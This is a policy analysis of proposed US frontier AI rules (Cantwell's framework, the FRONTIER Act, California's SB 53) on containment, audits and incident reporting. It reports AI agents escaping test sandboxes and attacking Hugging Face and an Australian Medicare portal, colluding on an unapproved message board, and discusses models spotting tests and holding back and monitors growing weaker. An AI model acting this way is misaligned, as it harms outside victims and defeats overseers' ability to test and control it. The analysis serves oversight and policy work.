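The first row matters because a rule that covers only harmful escapes would miss early warnings. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the FRONTIER Act's definition of a safety incident as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, even if it does no harm. But that definition determines what a company must report after an escape, while a containment standard would have to prevent the escape.

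Agents that meet the pass mark could still be likely to produce an escape when many of them run. If an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without escaping, testers can be 95 percent confident that it escapes less than about once in 1,000 runs. Around 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face episode. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be about 70 percent. To reduce that chance below 5 percent, each agent's escape rate would have to be lower than about 1 in 23,000, and testers would need roughly 70,000 runs without an escape to show this with the same confidence.

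Even this assumes the agents act independently. In July they shared a message board, so an agent that found a way out could have told the others. A standard that relied on the model's good behavior would therefore be a poor safeguard for large groups of agents. The second barrier would provide more of the protection, and an inspector could check it before the test began.

### Which models the standards would cover

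ARI wrote in August that "principles alone seldom make for useful legislative text". The largest gap in Cantwell's first principle is that it doesn't define a covered model. The standards would apply to systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", but developers often won't know whether a model qualifies until they have tested it.

Other proposals use different thresholds to decide which developers to cover. ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These figures are easy to check, but better training methods may make smaller models just as dangerous, so ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold regularly. According to FAI, the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall only on developers that meet its spending threshold and have earned more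 than $5 billion over three years. A well-funded startup with a powerful model and few customers would be exempt from those duties.

*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a bill that would instead cover models based on their capability. A model would be covered if it shows, or if someone could modify it to show, high performance on tasks posing serious risks to security or public safety. A board based at NIST would write the tests and reassess them periodically. This approach is closest to Cantwell's wording, and it would cover a small model designed for dangerous biology. However, it is difficult to decide who has to take the tests.

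A workable law could require any developer above a computing threshold to test its models, and use the results to determine which standards apply. The regulator could also designate smaller models that appear dangerous, as the European Union's rules allow.

Cantwell also doesn't specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The American bills that CSIS compared all set thresholds by number of casualties or amount of damage, as California's law does, but she also lists escaping AI agents, which may harm nobody. She seems to want standards that cover warning signs as well as disasters, and NIST would need to know which warning signs to include.

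The framework also sets no date for the first standards. If the audit requirement took effect before NIST finished them, no developer could pass and no covered model could be released. If Congress delayed the requirement until the standards were ready, developers could carry on as before, perhaps for years. In the meantime, Congress could hold developers to their own published frameworks, with a few federal minimums of the kind ARI proposes.

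## Testing and independent audits before release

Cantwell's second principle provides two kinds of check on whether developers meet the standards. Government and outside experts would test covered models continuously. The Senate Commerce Committee release adds that each model would have to pass an independent audit before its developer could release it.

A tester gives the model tasks, such as helping with a pathogen or breaking into a practice network, and records what it does. An auditor compares the evidence, including test results, with a written standard and decides whether the developer has met it. Under Cantwell's plan, a model that fails the audit cannot be released.

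Testing would continue after release, when customers connect the model to new tools and look for ways around its safeguards. Fable 5 provides a good reason for this, because the bypass that Amazon researchers found became known only after release. An auditor might well have missed it.

### Who would test for what

The Democratic committee aide who spoke to Roll Call suggested that different testers could handle different risks. Testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon might require national security expertise, while a third-party tester might have the expertise to study agents that deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The aide offered these only as examples, so Cantwell may not intend a strict division.

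The government already does some of its share of this work through CAISI's voluntary testing agreements. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that CAISI would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons under the agreements it announced in May.

Cantwell had argued for government testers at a hearing on July 30. The transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), shows that her witness, Asad Ramzanali, brought up the national laboratories. He said they employ biologists and nuclear weapons experts, and that the government should use all of them. Cantwell agreed in more general terms, saying the work often takes "some of the smartest people within our federal government". Her call for the laboratories to help lead the testing comes from her press release.

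Ramzanali also pointed out that a biological attack takes more than a capable model. The attacker would need biological agents and might use a cloud lab, which runs experiments for remote customers. He wanted the government to examine every part of that chain. A tester who gets dangerous instructions out of a model has therefore found only part of the threat, and a lab that screens its customers may be able to stop an attack more easily than the developer can.

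The aide's division is a sensible starting point, but making it rigid would be a mistake. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests how models behave as well as what they know. Testing for cyberattack risks also requires both kinds of tester, since intelligence agencies and private security firms each know things the other doesn't. To spot the worst case, an agent that can both escape and help build a weapon, somebody has to see both sets of results, and outside testers without security clearances can't see the classified ones. CAISI would be a natural place to combine the two sets.

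### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a more detailed plan for outside checks. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top executive at OpenAI, which would face those checks, had endorsed it.

The bill would have the Commerce Department license private auditors called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. It would apply to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with duties that increase in tiers by the developer's size. To move up a tier, a developer must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Both thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

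| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None required, but the developer publishes a report on each new model |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by an IVO of whether its safety practices are adequate |

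King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two checks to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see that a student has answered the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound. A company could pass the yearly audit by faithfully following a weak framework, because only the IVO would assess whether the framework was good enough.

King wants either threshold to be sufficient, so that the bill covers companies that spend heavily before they earn much. He would also count a model as "frontier" if it scored high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities, so that the bill could cover a powerful model trained with less computing power. Both changes would bring the bill closer to Cantwell's aim of covering systems according to the harm they could cause.

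A very large developer would choose its IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Under the U.S. House bill, the IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate a softer version first. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate. If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days. The government can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a major change to a model.

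The bill is less clear about what happens after a bad report. It penalizes a developer that denies access, fails to respond or misleads the government, but the same section lists no penalty for leaving a weakness unfixed. The new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. How much the assessments matter could therefore depend on how strict that official is, and under a lenient one they could become merely advisory.

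The bill creates the under secretary's post in one sentence of its definitions section. The commerce secretary would appoint this under secretary, whereas the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The bill's fees on large developers would pay only for registering them, so Congress would have to fund licensing and supervision from another source.

### Emergency orders

An IVO couldn't stop a release itself, but if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use.

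A provisional order would expire after 45 days, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, and the secretary could renew it only by making new findings. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage a repeat of the export-control directive, although officials could still try to justify one on other grounds. The secretary could issue an order only after finding a present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model with a serious but slower-moving problem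 could therefore stay on sale while its developer and its IVO argued about the remedy.

### Auditing a company and auditing a model

The FRONTIER Act does not require an outside assessment before each release. A very large developer could release a model the day after its IVO filed a report, and the next regular report might be six months away. Cantwell would require a separate audit of each covered model before its release.

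Suppose a company's framework promises to test every model for hacking skills and to add safeguards to any that score above a threshold. A company auditor would ask whether the threshold is sensible, interview the staff, and check that the last four models were tested, but might never examine the next model directly. A model auditor would test that model and might find that it can break into systems despite the safeguards. Those tests would reveal little, though, about whether thieves could steal the model or whether executives listen when their safety staff object.

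*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits look beyond single systems and cover information security, how a company makes safety decisions, and the models it uses internally. A test of the finished model would miss, for example, the internal warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed. The paper also finds that even the best current third-party assessments lack features standard in established industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. The FRONTIER Act would give its IVOs access to such information, and Cantwell's auditors would need it too.

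King adds that oversight built around company practices should stay useful longer. Customers increasingly modify models or build them into larger systems, so a check on the original model may miss dangers that arise from those changes. This is a fair criticism of relying on a single audit before release, but continuous testing would partly address it. The case for Cantwell's pre-release check is strongest when a new model is much more capable than the last. A company's procedures may have been adequate for every earlier model and still fail on that one, and nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public.

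Congress could combine the two. An auditor who already knew the company's procedures could focus the audit before release on what was new about the model, and would probably finish sooner.

It would also have to define "release". The FRONTIER Act counts a model as deployed once a company makes it available for outsiders to use, unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 to trusted partners would probably count, while sending the model to a tester would not. Without a definition, a developer could run a "preview" with hundreds of customers for months before calling it a release.

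### Models that suspect a test

An audit before release relies on the model behaving roughly the same way in testing as it will after release. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave differently in the two, and the audit results would then show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

But models can misbehave even when they appear to recognize a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored, which suggests they had recognized that they were being evaluated.

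Some tests are more vulnerable to this than others. A model that produces a working exploit has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. A failure is less conclusive because a model that expects a high score to bring restrictions could hold back. Tests for deception are the most vulnerable, because a model capable of deceiving its operator can choose not to do so during the test. Under the aide's division of labor, outside testers would run many of these tests.

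Continuous testing can help because it gathers evidence from real use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. Companies often use one AI system to monitor another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that such monitors can catch it misbehaving. The institute's tests of unreleased models suggest that catching misbehavior is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the accompanying technical report published on December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

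Monitoring after release has its own problems, so auditors could test the monitors too. They might plant deliberate misbehavior in an agent's work and measure how often the company's monitors catch it, and a standard could require a minimum catch rate. A model that passed its other tests would then fail the audit if nobody could reliably monitor it.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who established CAISI, draws a comparison with mathematics. In the same summer that AI agents were breaking into outside systems during tests, an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check. An AI model comes with no such proof that it will behave safely. Taylor wants public, standardized testing tools to help close this gap. These tools would also let a second auditor repeat the first one's work. However, a public test is easier for developers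 to train for and for models to recognize, so auditors would need some private tests as well.

### Models at work inside the company

The Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation, before any checks required for release would apply. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a wider change in which risks emerge earlier, during AI development. A developer may use a new model to write code or run experiments for months before customers see it. The model may work near the company's most sensitive systems, with fewer restrictions than the public version.

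Requiring an audit before release could make this problem worse. If an audit takes two months, the developer can use its most capable model internally for two more months. A company might also decide that a model is worth more as a private research tool than as a product and never release it, so the requirement would never apply.

Continuous testing would address this only if it began well before release. Testers would need access during training, and again before a company let the models act on its own computers. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies asked for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". That could mean a second check, requiring a developer to show that its containment and monitoring worked before it used a new model internally. This would be more intrusive than a release audit, since a company may train many experimental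 versions for each one it sells. Limiting the check to models that can act with little supervision would keep the number manageable.

The FRONTIER Act has no release gate, but its IVOs would have to assess the risks from models that a very large developer uses internally. Large developers would also have to send the government summaries of those risks, normally every three months. The summaries would show officials which companies were taking risks, but an agent can escape a sandbox in minutes, and officials would not receive a summary until long afterwards.

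More testing creates some risk, because a realistic test of hacking skill gives an agent tools it can misuse. Government testers have had accidents too. In August, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By October 1 it could resume most evaluation activity.

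UK AISI is one of the world's most experienced testers, so American agencies and private auditors should expect similar accidents. Continuous testing would protect the public only if testers met containment standards at least as strict as those for developers. The pause is also a problem for Cantwell's plan, because if American law had required those tests before release, every model waiting for them would have been delayed until the tester's systems were secure again.

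### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer selects its IVO. King sees an advantage in this because private auditors would compete for work and build reputations, and he says no developer wants an auditor known for being slow or incompetent. He traces this approach to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach them.

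But the developer picks the IVO and may also avoid one known for being strict, even though the public benefits from a demanding audit. The bill tries to correct this by requiring IVOs to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. IVOs would also face a serious threat to their business, because the government would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

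The bill weakens another source of discipline by giving IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, many firms would refuse the work, since few could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster. However, a merely careless auditor would risk little beyond its license. Congress could keep the immunity and reduce the conflict of interest by having the government assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

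The developers were also planning their own standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described reported plans to model it on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA has power over brokers partly because federal law requires most of them to join and a government agency supervises it. A purely voluntary AI authority would have neither advantage. It could still help develop testing methods, but a body run by the companies it checks would struggle to qualify as an independent auditor under either Cantwell's plan or the FRONTIER Act.

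Government audits aren't automatically independent, because an agency without enough experts of its own will end up relying on the company's experts. At the July hearing, Cantwell said self-certification "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation". Boeing, which builds airliners in her state, had its own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The case supports her demand for independence, but a federal regulator was formally in charge throughout.

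### Supply and delay

The number of audits need not be large. If five developers each released four covered models a year, and each audit occupied one team for 30 days, two teams could handle all 20 audits as long as the releases were evenly spaced. If each developer instead needed an audit for every monthly update, there would be 60 a year, enough to keep about five teams busy. These figures are invented, and releases tend to bunch together because the companies race each other. Even so, staffing the teams is probably the harder problem. Each would need experts in biology, hacking and machine learning, and many of the best candidates have worked for the companies they would audit, or own shares in them.

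Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A new auditing firm would therefore have to do research as well as inspections. The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's June blueprint suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That seems right for the first few years if Congress pays for it, though CAISI's small staff would be the obvious bottleneck.

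The best recent guide to how long an audit might delay a release is GPT-5.6. It reached the public 13 days after its limited launch, and CAISI ran further tests in between. But CAISI had no binding standard to check the model against, and only one company's model was under that kind of restriction. A full audit would probably take longer, at least at first.

A law must also settle what happens when the auditor is late. OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute warns that such a check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A company could also benefit from answering the testers' questions slowly. Under Cantwell's rule, by contrast, an understaffed auditor could delay a safe model's release for months.

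Under GPT-5.6's suggested compromise, if an audit ran past its deadline, the developer could release the model to a limited group of approved users while the auditor finished. Time the auditor spent waiting for information from the developer would not count toward the deadline, and general release would still require passing the audit.

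## Reporting serious failures, and penalties for breaches

No test or audit catches every failure. Cantwell's third principle would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and to publicly disclose potential risks and their mitigations, according to Roll Call. The Senate Commerce Committee's published title for the principle includes the word "consequences," which implies penalties for developers that don't comply.

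Public disclosure and incident reporting are quite different duties. In a public disclosure, a developer tells customers and researchers what it knows about a model's dangers, and it has time to prepare the text with its lawyers. In an incident report, it tells officials that something has gone wrong, possibly while it is still going wrong. The developer has to send the report before it fully understands what happened, and the report may contain details that would help an attacker.

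Cantwell would require developers to report incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement". She appears to have left the rest to a later bill, including what else counts as an incident, how soon a developer must report it, which agency receives the report, whether the public sees it, and whether anyone investigates. Her list of catastrophic risks includes agents escaping from test environments, so she presumably wants developers to report escapes even when nobody gets hurt.

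For public disclosure, she could borrow from the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill. It would require developers to publish a report on each new model by the day they release it, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to justify each redaction in general terms and send the Commerce Department the full version.

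Reports and audits tied to a model's release don't cover models that a company uses only internally. In their September letter, ARI and its allies complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with such models. A policy proposal from Anthropic would partly fill this gap. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, whether or not they had released anything, and would tell the government about critical safety incidents soon after they occur. The incident-reporting rule would need a specific deadline to be enforceable.

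### The rules compared

The table compares the main reporting rules that exist or that Congress is considering. The California entries come mostly from the law itself, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Regime | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
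| New York (RAISE Act) | Close to California's list | 72 hours | State officials, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; from 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
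| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | California's list, but loss of control and theft or tampering count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under secretary of commerce for AI security; in the 24-hour cases, law enforcement | $1 million per violation per day |

Illinois, whose transparency rules closely resemble those of the other two states, also requires incident reports.

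Which incidents must be reported matters more than the deadline, because a short deadline is useless if the developer doesn't have to report the incident. California and the FRONTIER Act list nearly the same incidents, but California usually requires that someone was hurt. Its list might not cover an agent that takes over a company's servers for a week and injures nobody. Obernolte and Trahan dropped that condition for loss of control, but they did not include the term in the bill's definitions, so a company might argue that an agent it shut down within an hour was never out of control.

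The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a company could be tempted to delay deciding that it has discovered one, perhaps by investigating for a month first. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin once a developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Developers could amend their reports later under either rule, which makes the shorter deadline fairly easy to meet.

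### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's wording supports them. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, since the agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. But officials would have had to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

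Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have accepted his original draft, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified.

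In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. Its proposal would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

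This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not much else. It would exclude an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any files, or one that seized control of its own developer's machines. OpenAI separately proposed stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security. The request to cover models in training is useful mainly because of the monitoring. Every incident report under SB 53 already covers whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the breach fell outside the law because of its effects, not because it started with internal use.

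OpenAI did notify European authorities of the attack by its own agents, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The EU's code of practice gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had no rule requiring a report.

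The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The public might still have learned very little, because reports would be confidential and the under secretary would give Congress only anonymous, aggregated information about them once a year. The public learned of the breach because OpenAI disclosed it. If companies felt that filing a confidential report was enough, a mandatory system could leave people knowing less than they did in the summer of 2026.

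### The Medicare breach

In a second OpenAI case, one of the company's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

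Better American reporting rules might not have helped him. SB 53 would have applied only if the breach hurt somebody or fell under the clause on deception. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department once it knew of one, but the reporting section does not require it to tell a foreign government or even the organization whose system the agent entered. The bill also limits access to incident reports to people with a specific need to know, so Commerce officials might reasonably hesitate to pass one to Canberra without clear permission.

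A duty to notify the victim would be a simple addition to Cantwell's framework. Data breach laws require companies to tell people when someone has exposed their personal information, but those laws mostly bind the organization that holds the data, which can't warn anybody about a breach it hasn't noticed. The AI developer has its agent's records and may be the first to know. It could tell the victim within a day or two, unless the police asked it to wait. To cover victims abroad, Cantwell could include this duty in the common international standards in her sixth principle.

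The deadlines in the table don't start until the developer learns of the incident, so if OpenAI had not known about the June breach until September, none would have started before then. A developer that keeps poor records of what its agents do, or never reads those records, may therefore have fewer incidents to report than a careful one.

### GovAI's and Carnegie's remedies

GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents through independent research, voluntary disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, it takes this as evidence of gaps in them. The inference is fair, but some of the incidents happened in places or at companies that no reporting rule covered, and better drafting in California won't cover them.

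The first two remedies in GovAI's brief would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A near miss might be an agent that finds a way out of its sandbox but stops at a second barrier. The developer has then learned that its first barrier doesn't work, and other companies that use the same software might learn that too.

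GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to the company behind it. An investigator looking into a breach needs to know what the agent did, in what order, and what instructions it had. A company that deletes those records after 30 days has destroyed the best evidence. Attribution would have been especially useful in Australia. If agents carried an identifier that the systems they visit could check, a portal's administrators might be able to trace an intruder without waiting for its developer to come forward. However, an agent trying to hide could remove a simple identifier, so developers would also need to keep their own records.

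GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigations that followed the Hugging Face breach and similar cases were voluntary and limited in scope. GovAI says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. The EU rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry. The FRONTIER Act is not much better. It requires the under secretary to "review" every developer's incident report, which an official could do without an on-site investigation.

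The obvious precedent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and publishes what it finds. It is separate from the aviation regulator, so it can criticize the regulator's rules as well as the airline. An AI equivalent would need authority to demand records and interview staff. It would also have to work fast, because the developer would probably have replaced the model by the end of a year-long investigation. For most incidents, a short public account of what failed, published within a month or two, would do more good than a definitive report much later.

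GovAI also recommends testing safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly, and requiring developers to plan how to fix failures. Someone would then check that the developers had made the changes and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. This follow-up is easy to overlook when drafting a bill, but without it the same failure could happen again even if the regulator received a perfect report within 72 hours.

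Ziosi and colleagues view SB 53 more favorably in a Carnegie Endowment report, calling it a "critical first step". They argue that acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

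By that test, the Hugging Face breach was a significant failure for the law, since California's reporting rules did not capture some of the year's most useful evidence. The Carnegie report accepts that the state still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how to triage that information as one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, so at least some of this advice should reach the people who need it.

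### When self-improvement counts as an incident

The only kind of incident that Cantwell has singled out, "unsafe recursive self-improvement," may be the hardest to define. Roll Call describes it as an AI model developing itself or other models without human instruction. Carnegie uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of AI research and development. A single agent that retrains a copy of itself could meet Roll Call's definition, while Carnegie's would apply only to a company whose researchers had become largely unnecessary.

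In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson examines how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. The distinction is unclear because developers already use models to write code and run experiments for the next model, and nobody would want a report every time they do.

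The phrase "without human instruction" is also easy to get around. A manager could tell a group of agents to improve the next model, then come back a month later. The agents would have had an instruction, but no person would have chosen the experiments, read the code or understood why the new model was better. A better test would be whether a person had approved the particular change and could have stopped it.

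A bill could list specific events instead. Developers might have to report an agent that starts a training run nobody authorized, alters the data or goals used to train its successor, or disables a safety test. Each of these happens at a particular time, so a 72-hour deadline makes sense. The deadline is harder to apply to the gradual automation of research, because if AI systems do 40 percent of a company's research in January and 80 percent in December, there is no single day from which to start counting.

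ARI's August blueprint includes a proposal that suits this gradual change. Covered developers would confidentially tell the federal government how far they had automated their own research and development, every quarter and whenever there was a material change. ARI mainly wants to ensure that the people writing and reviewing safety standards don't miss important advances that come from automation.

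The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries of internal risks, and similar summaries under California's law, depend on the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk, so a company that considered its automated research safe might report little about it. ARI would require the company to disclose the automation anyway, so officials could judge the risk themselves. Officials would need common measures, such as the share of experiments a person approved before they ran, because otherwise they would be comparing companies' guesses.

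Cantwell should adopt both quarterly figures and incident reports. NIST would use the quarterly figures to see when its standards were becoming outdated, and the government would learn from incident reports if an agent had started doing something dangerous that week.

### Too many reports, and reports with secrets in them

The wider the definition of an incident, the more reports officials must read. If developers sent in 20,000 reports a year, a plausible number given Cantwell and Rounds's October letter, and each took an hour to read, reading them would take about ten full-time staff, not counting any investigation. Companies might also over-report on purpose, because sending everything is cheaper than risking a daily penalty for missing an incident.

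This is a drawback, but it doesn't justify limiting reports to cases with casualties. NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others. Its analysts screen them and examine a small share in depth. AI developers could report serious escapes and attacks on outsiders within 72 hours, and send minor near misses in a monthly file with a standard format. Officials could then search these files for patterns, such as the same weakness appearing at three companies.

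A more selective trigger would also help. When an agent reaches a machine outside its approved list, a barrier has failed and an urgent report is needed. Failed attempts to reach a forbidden web address don't need urgent reports, because the barrier held and such attempts probably happen thousands of times a day.

Reporting failures threatens trade secrets less often than companies sometimes suggest. Officials usually need to know what the model did, which safeguard failed and whether the danger has passed, and a developer can explain this without revealing how it trained the model. ARI's disclosures on automated research are more sensitive, because how a company uses AI to speed up its research may be among its most valuable secrets.

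To address concerns about intellectual property, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes "differential disclosure," in which different recipients get different amounts of detail. A few officials might see everything about an incident, other developers might learn which kind of safeguard failed, and the public might get a plain summary. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

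Too much confidentiality, though, could keep other developers from learning about an escape route in time to close it. The FRONTIER Act's yearly anonymous summary would come much too late. Security researchers handle a similar problem with software flaws by first telling the people who can fix them and publishing later. A federal agency could send other developers an urgent warning within days, without naming the company, and publish an account once they had all fixed the weakness. It would have to guard the reports carefully, since a collection of every known way to defeat AI safeguards would tempt foreign spies.

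### Penalties, and the risk of punishing candor

The committee aide told Roll Call that the enforcement mechanism for Cantwell's framework would emerge in discussions as the principles became a bill. It could include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation.

A developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold would spend about $9 million a day on AI development, so California's maximum penalty for one violation would equal less than three hours of that spending. If the same developer hid an incident for 90 days after learning of it, the FRONTIER Act would allow a penalty of up to about $87 million. The EU maximum rises with a company's annual revenue and would be $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion.

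These are maximums, and a court or regulator could impose much less. Still, a daily penalty suits late reports because the fine grows with each day of delay. It works less well against a company that expects never to get caught. SB 53 addresses that problem by protecting employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers or violations, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Cantwell's bill would need something similar, because outsiders will often first learn of a hidden incident from an employee.

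Companies reasonably worry about reporting on themselves. The constitutional right against self-incrimination protects only individuals, so Congress can require a company to hand over evidence of its own failures. But a company that expects a lawsuit will let its lawyers write the report, and they will disclose as little as possible.

OpenAI's experience in California won't reassure other developers. The company disclosed the Hugging Face breach though no state rule required it to. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed the company, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on November 16 and, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), said that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the hack. He would have trouble arguing that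 OpenAI broke the law by failing to report the breach, since officials had already said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The lawsuit may well be justified. Hugging Face did nothing to invite the attack, and a company shouldn't escape responsibility for careless testing by publishing a blog post about it. But the lawsuit gives other developers a reason to keep quiet if their agents do something similar and the victim hasn't noticed. The FRONTIER Act could strengthen that reason, because the state attorneys general receiving incident reports under the Act can also sue developers under other state laws.

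GovAI's safe harbor would offer some protection in return for early and candid reports. Full immunity would be a mistake, because a reckless developer could avoid any penalty by promptly reporting every disaster. American aviation has two more limited arrangements. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though not for a crime or an accident. And a party suing for damages after a crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, but can still prove the case in other ways.

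For AI, the government could agree not to use a prompt, honest incident report as evidence in a penalty case against the company that filed it. The developer would have to preserve the underlying records, and prosecutors and victims could still rely on them. Regulators could also reduce penalties for self-reported near misses, since these leave no victim to compensate and the information is worth more than the fine.

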